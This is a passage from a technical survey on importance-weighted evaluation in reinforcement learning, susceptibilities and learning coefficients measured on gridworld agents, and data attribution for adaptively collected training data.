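$$\hat{V} + w\,\big(r - \hat{Q}(a)\big),$$

where $\hat{Q}(a)$ is the predicted reward of the action taken and $\hat{V}$ is the average prediction under the current policy. Suppose the value function predicts 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B, when the true rewards are 1 and 0. Then $\hat{V} = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73$. Samples of A add $1.8 \times 0.2 = 0.36$ and samples of B add $0.2 \times (-0.1) = -0.02$, for an average correction of 0.17 and the correct total of 0.90. With 1,000 samples, the standard error falls from 0.028 with plain weights to 0.006.

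The estimate is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it is correct if either the weights or the value function is correct. When the weights are exact, even a poor value function adds no bias, provided it was trained on separate data. Jiang and Li extend the estimate to sequences by applying a correction at every step. Those corrections are still multiplied by the accumulated ratios, so the value function must be very accurate when responses are long.

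### Sampling software and training software

All of this assumes that the recorded probabilities are right. Large training systems usually generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the difference is small on average but can reach 1.0 for extreme tokens. In models that route each token to a few specialised subnetworks, a tiny rounding difference can change the route. Li, Liu and colleagues give an example in which the two programs' probabilities for a single token are 0.9 and 0.001, which differ by a factor of 900.

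*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the mismatch to BF16, the commonly used number format. Switching to FP16, which is eight times more precise, brought the two programs' probabilities much closer together.

Li, Zhou and Lan separate the mismatch from learning by having the trainer also score each response with the sampler's old parameters:

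$$\ln \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}}{\mu_{\text{sampler}}} = \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}} + \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{sampler}}}.$$

The first term on the right is due to learning and the second to software. With a sampler that stored numbers in eight bits, the software term stayed near 0.02 per token but reached 8.9 over long responses, which changes the weight by a factor of about 7,000. The software term did not noticeably bias the training updates after a correction, but a weighted average of rewards has no such correction.

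The denominator should therefore be the probability with which the sampler drew each token, accounting for any cut-off of unlikely tokens. Programs need to save this probability during generation, especially in systems like PipelineRL, where the parameters can change partway through a response, so the whole text may not come from a single checkpoint.

### An average, not a curve for each sample

Even perfect weights restore only an average under the current policy. Researchers want this average when they measure expected reward on fixed prompts with a fixed reward function, and a weighted average of regret plays a similar role in singular learning theory. The average is much less useful for loss, because the restored value of 0.325 is the on-policy loss, which does not show which action the policy prefers.

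Multiplying a sample's loss by its weight also does not produce a better per-sample curve. The loss on B rises from 0.693 to 2.303, but its weighted loss falls from 0.693 to 0.461, which makes it look as if the model had learned to predict B. For any fixed response, the weighted loss is proportional to $-\pi \ln \pi$, which rises until the response's probability reaches 0.37 and then falls. The weighted loss can therefore rise at first even when the response is steadily becoming more likely. The weight also does not measure how much a response influenced training, which is a separate causal question.

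### One common policy for all checkpoints

Averages become comparable if the weights point to one common policy $\nu$ instead of to each checkpoint's own. If policy $\mu_i$ wrote response $y_i$, the average loss at checkpoint $t$ is approximately

$$L_\nu(t) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \frac{\nu(y_i \mid x_i)}{\mu_i(y_i \mid x_i)}\,\big[-\ln \pi_t(y_i \mid x_i)\big].$$

The weights no longer depend on $t$, so this is a sum of ordinary loss curves with constant weights, and it changes only if the model does. The choice of $\nu$ still matters, because each comparison is valid for its own mix of actions. In the two-action example, the model's loss rose on the old data and fell on the new data. With a common policy that chooses A 70% of the time, the loss rises slightly, from 0.693 to 0.765.

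Pooling responses keeps the weights under control. Suppose $K$ checkpoints contribute equally many responses to each prompt, and $\nu$ is one of them. Instead of dividing by the probability under the checkpoint that wrote the response, one can divide by the average probability under all $K$:

$$w(y) = \frac{\nu(y \mid x)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(y \mid x)} \le K.$$

The weight cannot exceed $K$ because $\nu$ is one of the terms in the average. The expected effective share is therefore at least about $1/K$, however long the responses are. With 20 checkpoints and 500 responses from each, that is at least about 500 effective responses, as many as the chosen checkpoint wrote. Other checkpoints' responses add precision only where the policies overlap. Computing the weights requires all 20 checkpoints to score all 10,000 responses, which is already necessary for the per-token loss matrix.

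Using a common policy also makes errors in the weights less harmful. Clipping or a software mismatch may change how much each response counts, but if the same weights apply at every checkpoint, the average still compares the checkpoints on the same text in the same proportions.

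## Susceptibilities measured on reinforcement-learning agents

Importance weights can recover a policy's average reward or regret, but an average doesn't show which parts of the network produce the behaviour. In pretrained models, researchers study this with susceptibilities. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) adapts the method to reinforcement learning by replacing next-token loss with regret and giving the extra weight to a start state, such as an opening position in a game, instead of a token in its context.

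### The covariance formula for regret

Let $\Lambda(s)$ be the probability that an episode begins in state $s$, and let $G_s(\theta)$ be the policy's regret from that state. The overall regret is the weighted average

$$G(\theta) = \sum_s \Lambda(s)\, G_s(\theta).$$

The local posterior, the cloud of altered copies around the checkpoint, has the same form as for language models, with $G$ in place of the loss. Giving start state $s$ slightly more weight changes the average regret in proportion to $G_s - G$, and the same calculation as before then gives

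$$\chi^C_s = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\; G_s - G\big], \qquad \phi_C(\theta) = G(\theta) - G(\theta^*),$$

where only the parameters in component $C$ vary in $\phi_C$. In the language-model version, which Gordon and colleagues used to find clusters of tokens, the loss on one token stands where $G_s$ stands here.

Suppose that episodes begin in X or Y with equal probability, and that the cloud for one component contains four equally likely settings:

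| Setting | Regret from X | Regret from Y | Average regret | Regret from Y minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The covariance between the last two columns is 0.0075, so the susceptibility of Y is −0.0075. Changes to this component that raise overall regret raise it more when the agent starts from Y. The susceptibility of X is +0.0075, because susceptibilities always average to zero over the start-state distribution.

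A cautious reading of a negative susceptibility is that performance from that start state depends on the component more than average. Elliott and colleagues read it more loosely, as a sign that extra weight on the start state makes the component effectively simpler, and they read a positive value as a sign that it makes the component more complex. But a susceptibility can be negative even when reweighting leaves the LLC unchanged. If the average regret is $u^2$ in a single parameter $u$, and the regret from state $s$ is $2u^2$, the LLC is 1/2 for any mixture of the two. The formula still gives $s$ a susceptibility of $-1/(2(n\beta)^2)$, because the regret from $s$ is more sensitive to $u$. Elliott and colleagues note that the exact LLC can't change gradually, and that susceptibilities describe the landscape at a finite $n\beta$.

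### Fixed start states, changing trajectories

Each checkpoint takes different paths from the same start state, but those paths follow from its parameters. As long as the environment's rules and the reward don't change, $G_s$ is therefore the same function of the parameters at every checkpoint, like the expected reward on a fixed prompt.

This satisfies the first three premises for comparing susceptibilities, with a start state as the sample, $\Lambda$ as the distribution, and regret as the loss. The fourth premise, that the checkpoint lies near a minimum, still needs checking.

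Susceptibilities of this kind lose resolution because each one is defined for a whole start state, so they can't identify which move mattered. For a language model, each would be defined for a whole prompt and would no longer distinguish between tokens in the response.

### The LLC for policies and its main assumption

The LLC can also be estimated here, as $n\beta$ times the rise in average regret across the cloud. In their January paper, Elliott and colleagues proved that a Bayesian learner trades regret against this measure of complexity. After $n$ episodes, the probability it gives to the neighbourhood of a minimum with regret $G_0$ and LLC $\lambda$ is roughly proportional to $e^{-nG_0}\, n^{-\lambda}$. If one policy has a regret 0.1 lower than another but an LLC 10 higher, the learner gives more probability to the simpler policy until about 650 episodes and to the lower-regret one after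 that. The theory therefore predicts that regret falls in steps while the LLC rises.

The proof assumes that no possible episode earns more than the best expected return from its start state. An optimal policy therefore obtains the optimal return in every episode, not just on average. Environments without randomness meet this condition if the network can represent an optimal policy. The condition fails if, for example, the agent must choose between a certain return of 0.9 and a gamble that yields 2 or 0 with equal probability. The optimal policy is to gamble, which has an expected return of 1, but half of its episodes earn 2.

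By the same reasoning, a single-turn task with a fixed checker can meet the condition, because a given response always earns the same score. A judge whose verdicts vary, or a tool with random output, would usually violate it. Before a policy is optimal, the theorem for sampled regret, unlike the version for exact regret, also needs a condition on variance, which researchers have to verify for each plateau.

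Real agents learn by policy gradients rather than Bayesian updating, and how the two are related is an open problem. The experiments test whether the predicted pattern appears anyway.

### The gridworld experiment

In each episode, a mouse starts in one cell of an 11-by-11 grid and cheese lies in another, which makes $121 \times 120 = 14{,}520$ start states. The mouse moves one cell at a time, and reaching the cheese on move $T$ earns a reward of $0.98^{T-1}$. From ten moves away, the shortest path earns 0.834 and a path with two extra moves earns 0.801, so the longer path has a regret of 0.033. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest.

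The network has 197,444 parameters in six components: three convolutional blocks that process the grid as an image, two fully connected layers and an output layer. Elliott and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE without a baseline and measured susceptibilities for each component. The LLC averages below come from 25 runs in the January paper, and the standard deviations of the susceptibilities come from ten runs in the May paper.

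| Stage | Behaviour | Mean LLC | Spread of susceptibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 | 0.00035 |
| Phase 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 0.0031 |
| Phase 3, start | Heads straight for the cheese | 329 for the phase as a whole | 0.0119 |
| Phase 3, end | Heads straight for the cheese | | 0.0022 |

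The LLC rose as regret fell, as the theory predicts. Elliott and colleagues found that the averages for the three phases do not lie on a straight line when plotted against regret, so the LLC is not just regret on another scale.

The susceptibilities also agree with what is known about the policy. In phase 1, the mouse behaved the same way wherever the cheese was, so the network did not need to process the image, and the convolutional blocks accounted for only 1.2% of the variance in susceptibilities. From phase 2 on, when the agent had to use the positions of the mouse and cheese, these blocks accounted for most of the variance.

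Even in phase 1, the susceptibilities separated start states that let the mouse reach the cheese from those that did not. Elliott and colleagues call this a latent geometric "understanding" of the environment, but the separation could come simply from where the policy earns reward, without any representation of the grid inside the network. If the mouse almost never reaches the cheese from a start state, small changes to the parameters hardly affect the regret there. All such states then have nearly the same $G_s$ across the cloud, and so nearly the same susceptibility.

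The result from phase 3 is harder to explain this way. When the phase began, start states fell into two clusters. One contained the states that the phase 2 policy already solved, in which the mouse was below or to the right of the cheese, and the other contained the rest. The new policy was close to optimal from both, so its returns did not reveal the division.

### Internal change with nearly constant behaviour

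During phase 3, the policy hardly changed but the measurements did. Across 30 runs, the LLC fell to a median of 36% of its starting value by the end of the phase. Across the ten runs in the table, the spread of susceptibilities shrank by an average factor of 7.1. The two clusters also moved closer together.

Part of that convergence is a change of scale. The raw distance between the clusters fell almost monotonically during training (rank correlation −0.96), but the correlation was only −0.52 after dividing the distance by the spread within the clusters. Comparisons of susceptibilities between checkpoints should therefore report both the raw and the normalized distance, because uniform shrinkage would bring all the points closer without changing their arrangement.

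Comparing runs at the same training step can also mislead if they are at different points of the same process. In a second set of 104 runs, trained with a different mixture of start states and less discounting, 25 skipped phase 2. At the end of training, their susceptibilities differed significantly from those of the runs that had passed through it (p = 0.00016). But the runs had entered phase 3 at different times, so they had spent different amounts of time simplifying. When Elliott and colleagues compared every run 6,000 steps after it entered phase 3, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.15).

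### Removing the "streak" states

In phase 1, a few start states stood out as short lines, or "streaks", in the susceptibility plots. In one streak, the cheese was directly below the top-left corner and the mouse was in the top row. In the other, the cheese was directly to the right of the corner and the mouse was in the left column. Elliott and colleagues guessed that these states help the agent move from phase 2 to phase 3, and tested this by removing them from training. In separate control runs, they instead removed the mirror-image states at the bottom-right corner.

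| Start states removed | Runs | Reached phase 3 by step 5,000 | Reached phase 3 by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 35.2% | 91.4% |
| Mirror-image states | 100 | 37.0% | 89.0% |
| Streak states | 100 | 18.0% | 67.0% |

There are at most 22 streak states, and fewer than 0.1% of training episodes start in one. Removing so few had a large effect, which is good evidence that they matter causally.

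It is weaker evidence that susceptibilities were needed to find these states. A mouse in the top row that keeps moving up or left ends in the corner, one step above the cheese. A single rare move down then earns the first reward for going somewhere other than the corner. Someone who knew the phase 1 policy might have picked out these states as stepping stones without measuring anything. That would be much harder in a larger environment, so a method that identifies a few influential start states would be more valuable there.

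The researchers also tried to use susceptibilities in reverse, calculating a new start-state distribution that should change the distance between the phase 3 clusters. The results were not clear enough to pursue.

### Where activation steering disagrees

A separate set of runs placed both mouse and cheese at random, so no direction had a special role in training. Yet at step 2,000, 80 of 101 runs had one or two preferred directions. In one run, states with the mouse directly to the right of the cheese might have clearly lower susceptibilities than states where the two were diagonal.

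The initial parameters seem to determine the preferred direction. Elliott and colleagues trained agents from two sets of initial parameters, several times each, with different random episodes. Every run from the same initial parameters developed the same preferred direction, although the training trajectories differed. The researchers warn that this may not hold elsewhere, because their very large batches kept chance differences in the data small.

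To check whether the preferred directions mattered inside the network, they used activation steering, which adds a vector to a network's internal activity and records whether its output changes. For each position, they recorded the activity with the cheese in its original place and again with the cheese reflected to the other side of the mouse. They then added increasing multiples of the difference until the network's top choice was no longer to move towards the cheese. A position that needs a larger multiple is more resistant to steering.

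Early in phase 3, preferred directions were more resistant than the others by 0.076 on average, measured in the second fully connected layer. This supports the susceptibility results because the measurement uses activity inside the network, not regret.

At the end of training, the two methods gave different results. The susceptibilities now identified a preferred direction in only 2 of 97 runs, which suggests that the asymmetry had disappeared. But the directions identified early were still harder to steer away from, and the gap had grown to 0.127. A much looser criterion identified directions from the final susceptibilities in 67 runs, but these were harder to steer away from by only 0.024, which is not statistically significant.

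So similar susceptibilities do not show that a network treats two start states the same way. This may be because regret depends only on the actions, though the experiments do not test this explanation. As a policy becomes more certain, a small parameter change may weaken its preference for the right move without changing which move it chooses. The regret then hardly changes, and the covariance shrinks. Steering, by contrast, measures how much change it takes to alter the choice.

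Steering also complicates the explanation for the two clusters in phase 3. Elliott and colleagues proposed that the agent kept a simple routine from phase 2 for the easy states and added a more complex one for the rest. If so, runs that skipped phase 2 should show less of this asymmetry, but under steering they showed more (0.193 against 0.111 at the start of phase 3). The clusters do appear in the measurements, but their origin remains unexplained.

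### Choosing the start-state distribution

The formula requires a start-state distribution, which can differ from the one used in training. An estimate is on-distribution if it uses the training distribution and off-distribution otherwise. If every run is measured on the same distribution, any difference in the measurement must come from the networks.

Elliott and colleagues tested whether training data can influence the preferred direction. They replaced 20% or 30% of the random start states with states in which the mouse was directly to the right of the cheese. That direction became the only preferred one in 60 of 100 runs at 20% and 77 of 100 at 30%, compared with about 15% of ordinary runs. They measured every run on the uniform distribution, so the extra states could not have produced this difference just by changing the measurement. Measuring each run on its own training distribution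 would have left that possibility open.

A common distribution is useful only if the checkpoint is near a minimum of the regret that distribution defines. A policy that is optimal from every start state is always at such a minimum, because every $G_s$ is then zero and no weighted average of the $G_s$ can be negative. An agent in phase 3 is close to optimal from every start state.

If a policy is still a compromise between start states, however, changing their weights can move the minimum away from the checkpoint. Suppose that the regret from X is $u^2$ and the regret from Y is $(u-1)^2$, so no value of $u$ minimizes both. With equal weights, the minimum is at $u = 0.5$. If X has 80% of the weight, the minimum is at 0.2, and the old checkpoint at 0.5 is on a slope. With $n\beta = 30$ and a negligible pull towards the checkpoint, the estimated LLC there is −2.2, although a true LLC cannot be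 negative.

For this reason, Elliott and colleagues consider off-distribution estimates questionable before phase 3 and do not use them there. In their January paper, they had argued that the policies defining the intermediate phases are the same for every mixture of start states, so the LLC of one model could be estimated under several mixtures. The later position is safer because the same policy can be a minimum for one mixture and lie on a slope for another.

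In one informative exception in the January paper, Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC using only start states with the cheese in the corner. Policies from phases 2 and 3 both have zero regret on these states, so the premise about minima holds in both phases, but regret cannot distinguish the two policies. The LLC still often jumped or changed direction at the transition between the two phases. The estimates were much noisier than on-distribution ones, both within and between runs.

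Even when a checkpoint is near a minimum for both distributions, the two estimates can disagree. Among the runs with the second mixture, the ranking of directions by on-distribution susceptibility had an average correlation of 0.49 with their ranking by resistance to steering at the end of training, compared with 0.16 for the uniform distribution. At the start of phase 3, however, the off-distribution values helped to predict resistance beyond what the direction alone predicted, and the on-distribution values did not. Neither choice is better throughout. Each compares a start state with a different average, so using a common distribution makes runs comparable, but the resulting estimates are not the only correct ones.

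### Scoring each checkpoint against its own outputs

The opposite choice is a loss that each checkpoint minimises by construction, like the KL loss that Ji and colleagues used on pretrained models. Elliott and colleagues do not test such a loss on policies, and what follows is a derivation from the definitions.

For a language model, sample responses $y$ from checkpoint $t$ on fixed prompts $x$, and use them to score altered copies of the same checkpoint:

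$$L_t(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\big[-\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H(\pi_t) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

Only the KL term depends on $\theta$, so every checkpoint is at a global minimum of its own loss. The estimated LLC therefore can't be negative if the program computes the loss exactly.

But the loss is now a different function at each checkpoint. In the earlier word problem, the policy began with "Let" 20% of the time at an early checkpoint and 80% at a late one, and its algebra after "Let" never changed. Suppose a component affects only the algebra, and that changing it by $\delta$ costs $k\delta^2$ whenever the policy uses algebra. If $q$ is the probability of "Let", the average cost is $qk\delta^2$. With $n\beta k$ equal to the strength $\gamma$ of the pull towards the checkpoint, the estimated LLC is

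$$\hat\lambda = \frac{q}{2q+1}.$$

It rises from 0.14 to 0.31 between the two checkpoints. The component does exactly what it did before, but it appears to have become twice as complex because the policy uses it more often.

A partial remedy is to fix the prefixes and use each checkpoint's own next-token probabilities as the targets. If half of the prefixes begin with "Let" at both checkpoints, the estimate is 0.25 each time. Each checkpoint is still at a minimum, and the prefixes no longer change between checkpoints, but the targets still do. These losses also contain no reward, so even a policy that answers every question wrongly is at a minimum.

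| Loss that defines the cloud | Same function at every checkpoint? | Checkpoint at a minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Regret on the training start states | Yes within a run, if the distribution is fixed | At the optimum, and perhaps approximately on plateaus |
| Regret on common start states | Yes, also between runs | Guaranteed only if the policy is optimal from all of them |
| Next-token loss on fixed text | Yes | Usually not |
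| Next-token loss on the checkpoint's own responses | No | Always |

Comparability and closeness to a minimum therefore conflict for most of training. The gridworld agent satisfies both at the end because one policy is best from every start state and the network is large enough to learn it. A language model that solves some prompts and fails others is not guaranteed to satisfy both.

### Exact regret, and what sampling would add

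The regret estimate is defined with importance weights, so in principle it can use stored trajectories from any policy, but the experiments did not depend on this. With 14,520 states and known rules, Elliott and colleagues could calculate the regret of any policy exactly, and they used the exact values in the covariance. The sampler needed episodes to estimate gradients, but each altered copy of the network generated its own episodes. In the January paper, they explain that reweighting the checkpoint's episodes would give the same gradient on average, usually with more variance. The results are therefore not evidence that importance-weighted regret is precise enough for susceptibilities when responses are long.

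Sampled regret would also introduce a bias that exact regret avoids. The average regret appears twice in the formula, in $\phi_C$ and in $G_s - G$. If both estimates of it use the same episodes, the sampling error enters with opposite signs and makes the susceptibility too high by the variance of that error. With rewards of 0 and 1, a success rate of 50% and 1,000 episodes per setting, the bias is 0.00025, not far below the whole spread of susceptibilities in phase 1. It is the same for every start state, so it doesn't change the differences between them, but it can make a negative susceptibility positive. Using separate episodes for the two estimates removes the bias.

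### Extending the method to language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits the framework readily, because the prompt serves as a start state and the reward model scores the response. Elliott and colleagues propose two perturbations, giving some prompts more weight or changing the rewards on particular prompts. They also suggest studying the reward model itself to find which features of the preference data it handles together. That would be an ordinary supervised problem with a fixed dataset.

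The main obstacle for the policy is the amount of computation required. In a pretrained model, computing the loss on a fixed token takes one forward pass for each draw from the cloud, but measuring regret requires the altered model to generate responses. In the gridworld, each chain of draws took 6,000 steps with 4,800 episodes per step, or 28.8 million episodes. With five chains for each of the six components and five for the whole network, the total is about a billion episodes per checkpoint. A language model generating that many responses of 1,000 tokens each would produce about a trillion tokens. Sampling for the May paper took about 9,000 GPU-hours, three times as many as training all the networks, which have fewer than 200,000 parameters each.

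Elliott and colleagues suggest substitutes for regret that need less computation, such as learned value functions or a reformulation that resembles per-token loss. Both need care. For example, a value function that predicts the checkpoint's expected reward from the prompt alone gives the same number for every altered copy, so every covariance with it is zero. The value function would have to depend on what the altered copy does, perhaps by scoring the actions that copy is most likely to take.

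A per-token substitute for regret could keep the checkpoint's responses fixed and weight their log-probabilities by advantage. Its gradient is correct at the checkpoint, but further away its value can fall without limit, like the ordinary policy-gradient "loss". The cloud of altered copies could then drift towards settings with low values of the substitute but high regret. Importance weights would correct this only for copies whose responses remain similar to the checkpoint's.

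Perturbing rewards raises a further difficulty because it can move the minimum. Suppose two answers to a prompt are both correct and earn a reward of 1, so any split between them is optimal. If the reward for the first answer rises by 0.01, only a policy that always gives that answer is optimal. A checkpoint that splits them evenly then has a regret of 0.005, which it could reduce by giving the first answer more often. Giving the whole prompt more weight instead would leave every split optimal. Elliott and colleagues note that the covariance still makes sense when the minimum moves, but its geometric interpretation needs more care.

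With a KL penalty, the natural loss is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the policy to its target $\pi^*$. Reweighting prompts does not change any prompt's target, so a network that matches all the targets still minimizes the loss. Changing a response's reward, however, moves the target. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.5$, raising the better response's reward from 1 to 1.1 moves its optimal probability from 0.881 to 0.900.

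Work on language models appears to be under way. In mid-2026, Timaeus, the research non-profit behind both papers, published a version of Pythia-1B whose file name indicates GRPO training on a sentiment task. A short sentiment task scored by a fixed classifier would need little compute for rollouts and would keep the reward function constant.

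## What frozen data can and cannot say about a training sample's influence

A plot of the loss on a fixed response shows how the model's prediction of that response changed during training, but not how training on the response affected the model. Updates on other responses can make a response more likely even if the model never trained on it. Conversely, training on a response from step 50 might have led the model to a method that it used from then on, even though the loss on that response hardly changed.

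Data attribution tries to trace a model's behaviour back to its training samples, usually by estimating how the final model would differ if one sample had been given more or less weight. (Susceptibilities also concern reweighted data, but they describe the parameters around one checkpoint, not the course of a run.) Removing a sample in pretraining changes the parameters but leaves the rest of the training text unchanged, whereas in reinforcement learning the changed policy would also have written different responses from that point on.

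### Replay and recollection

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two counterfactuals. Replay trains the changed learner on the data that the original run later collected. Recollection, which Rege calls conditional intervention, keeps everything up to and including the sample and then lets the changed learner collect its own data.

Replay and recollection both apply to one occurrence of a sample. The same response at step 10 and at step 500 counts as two occurrences, because the policy that learned from it was different each time. When later data don't depend on the learner, as in pretraining, recollection has the same effect as replay averaged over the possible later data, so the distinction hardly matters.

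Rege shows the difference with a two-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two options, called arms. Each arm pays a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability and 0 otherwise. If the learner chooses arm 1 with probability $p_t$, it updates that probability by

$$\ln\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = \ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} + \eta_t\, w_t\, r_t \times \begin{cases} 1/p_t & \text{after arm 1} \\ -1/(1-p_t) & \text{after arm 0.} \end{cases}$$

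Here $r_t$ is the reward, $\eta_t$ is the step size, and $w_t$ is the sample's weight, normally 1. A rewarded arm becomes more likely, and a reward of 0 changes nothing. Dividing by the arm's probability gives rare choices a larger effect, which compensates for their rarity.

Suppose arm 1 always gives a reward and arm 0 gives one 90% of the time. The learner starts with $p_1 = 0.25$, and the two step sizes are $(\ln 3)/4$ and 1.5. It pulls arm 1, gets a reward, and moves to $p_2 = 0.5$. If we set the weight of this pull to 0, the learner stays at 0.25. The table shows where the learner ends up after a second pull.

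| Second pull | Chance in the original run | Chance if the first pull is ignored | Final $p$, first pull counted | Final $p$, first pull ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1, reward 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| Arm 0, reward 1 | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| Arm 0, reward 0 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

In the original run, the final probability of the better arm averages 0.523. Replay, which keeps the original chances and changes only the learner, gives 0.528, so by that measure the first pull did slight harm. Recollection also changes the chances and gives 0.296, so the first pull helped a great deal.

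Replay goes wrong here because each push is divided by $p_t$. A learner at 0.25 gets a very large push when it pulls arm 1, to make up for how rarely it should pull that arm. In the replay, it gets that push as often as a learner at 0.5 would have pulled the arm.

Rege proves that the signs can also differ for very small changes in weight. In this example, the effect per unit of extra weight on the first pull is −0.010 under average replay and +0.226 under recollection. The proof, like this example, uses a rewarded pull. The paper's informal explanation of the reversal instead involves a first pull that earned nothing, which has no effect under this update rule.

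### The part that replay leaves out

For a small change in weight, the two effects differ by a single term. Let $c$ be a continuation, meaning all the data collected after the sample, and let $F(c)$ be the final result that the original learner reaches on it. If $\dot Q(c)$ is the rate at which the probability of $c$ changes as the sample gains weight, then

$$I_{\text{recollection}} = \mathbb{E}\big[I_{\text{replay}}\big] + \sum_c \dot Q(c)\, F(c).$$

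This is the product rule applied to an average whose probabilities and results both depend on the weight. In the bandit, extra weight on the first pull raises the chance of choosing arm 1 next at a rate of 0.275. The final $p$ is 0.953 after arm 1 and averages 0.093 after arm 0, so the shift in data contributes $0.275 \times 0.860 = 0.236$. Adding the replay effect of −0.010 gives a total of 0.226. The order of the changes makes no difference to this split when the change in weight is very small, though it would if the pull were removed entirely, as it did for on-policy loss.

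More replays cannot supply the missing term. Rege proves this with a learner whose only parameter, $\theta$, equals $w-1$ after the first sample and is therefore 0 in the original run. The next observation is 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-\gamma\theta})$ and 0 otherwise, where $\gamma$ is a property of the environment, and that observation is the final result. In the original run, 0 and 1 each have probability 0.5 whatever $\gamma$ is. A replay reuses the logged observation, so the first sample appears to have no influence. When the data is collected again, the first sample's influence is $\gamma/4$, which is +0.5 for $\gamma = 2$ and −0.5 for $\gamma = -2$.

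These two environments differ in how they react to a changed learner. The original learner's data don't contain that information, so even someone who knew the probability of every possible log, and the result of replaying each one at every weight, couldn't tell the environments apart.

### When logged data are enough

In the bandit, however, we know how the data respond to a changed learner, because the learner affects them only by choosing arms. Rege proves that logged data determine the recollection effect in contextual bandits, a broader class of problems where the learner sees a context (such as a prompt) before each action. The result requires that the learner's parameters affect only the action probabilities, not how contexts and rewards arise from the recorded history. The action probabilities and the update rule must also be known, the final result must be computable from the data,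 and there must be overlap, meaning that the original learner could have produced every continuation that the changed one can.

Importance weights can then adjust one learner's data to match the other's choice probabilities. The changed learner chooses arm 1 with probability 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the original, so it chooses arm 1 half as often and arm 0 one and a half times as often. Weighting the replay results by 0.5 for arm 1 and 1.5 for arm 0 gives 0.296, the same result as recollection, without new pulls.

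This determines the effect from the probabilities of all continuations, but a real run supplies only one. The weight is also a product over every action until the end of training. Suppose that a language model has 100 million tokens still to generate, and that removing a sample changes each token's log-probability independently, with a standard deviation of 0.0001. By the earlier formula, the effective share of the data is about 37%, where each data item is a complete continuation of the training run. With a standard deviation of 0.0003, the share is about 0.01%.

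The proof fails if the learner's parameters affect rewards or contexts in an unknown way, because two environments can then produce identical original data and still respond differently to a changed learner. The example with $\gamma$ shows this for both cases, since its second observation could be a reward or a prompt.

A reward model that developers retrain on the policy's responses can fall into this failing case, although Rege does not discuss this example. If the log contains every response and label used for retraining, later rewards depend only on recorded history, and the positive result can still apply. But if developers retrain on fresh responses that the log omits, the reward for a given response depends on the policy's parameters in a way the log doesn't record. A program that picks prompts using unrecorded tests of the current policy would create the same problem for contexts.

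Small learning rates partly solve the problem. For the bandit, Rege bounds the gap between average replay and recollection by a quantity that shrinks with the square of the learning rate, if the policy stays away from probabilities of 0 and 1. But with a constant learning rate, the bound also grows with the square of the number of remaining rounds. If $p$ stays between 0.1 and 0.9, the learning rate is 0.001 and 100 rounds remain, the bound on the gap is 0.625, while the pull's immediate effect on $p$ is at most 0.0025. The true gap may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that replay is accurate over a long run. Language models also often give tokens probabilities very close to 0 or 1, so they may not meet the theorem's condition.

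### Influence within one PPO round

Practical methods mostly avoid the problem by studying a short stretch of training. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) examines a single round of PPO, in which the policy collects a batch of records and is then updated on it several times. No new data arrive between those updates, so replay and recollection give the same result until the round ends.

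The score estimates how much the updates from one record change a chosen target. If a record changes two parameters by 0.01 and −0.02, and the target's slopes with respect to those parameters are 3 and 1, the target rises by about $0.03 - 0.02 = 0.01$. One target is the log-probability of a particular action in a particular state. Another, used as a proxy for expected return, is the average log-probability of the batch's actions, weighted by their advantages.

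The method was useful for debugging. In FrozenLake, a small grid game, Hu and colleagues compared the advantages used in training with more accurate estimates from many extra episodes. The advantages of the most harmful records tended to have large errors and often had the wrong sign, so training had rewarded bad moves or penalised good ones.

They also tracked which records most strengthened one behaviour in a driving simulator, slowing down behind another vehicle. At first, these were records in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later, they came mostly from similar traffic situations, and near convergence the scores were mostly noise. The target was the same throughout, but each round's records came from a new batch, so some of the change could reflect which situations the policy was encountering as well as how it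 generalised from them.

To test the scores, Hu and colleagues removed records with negative influence and repeated the round from the same starting parameters. Returns consistently improved. Doing this in every round let the agents match standard PPO in 20% to 67% fewer rounds across six environments, whereas removing records at random made training worse. These figures use the best of several removal fractions, so they somewhat overstate the benefit. When they trained GPT-Neo 2.7B, a language model, to produce less toxic text, filtering removed about half the data and cut total runtime to roughly a quarter.

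This is good evidence that the scores identify groups of records that hurt the current update. It provides little evidence about any one record's effect on the final policy. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation. Rege suggests reading such methods as approximations to truncated re-collection, in which the changed learner affects data collection for only a few rounds.

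### Following influence across rounds

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, estimate a sample's influence over several rounds. Their target is recollection: remove one occurrence of a sample, continue training with new rollouts from the changed policy, and measure the difference at the end. Instead of retraining, they estimate how the initial difference in parameters, $\Delta$, grows or shrinks with each later update:

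$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = A\,\Delta + B\,\Delta_{\text{start of round}}.$$

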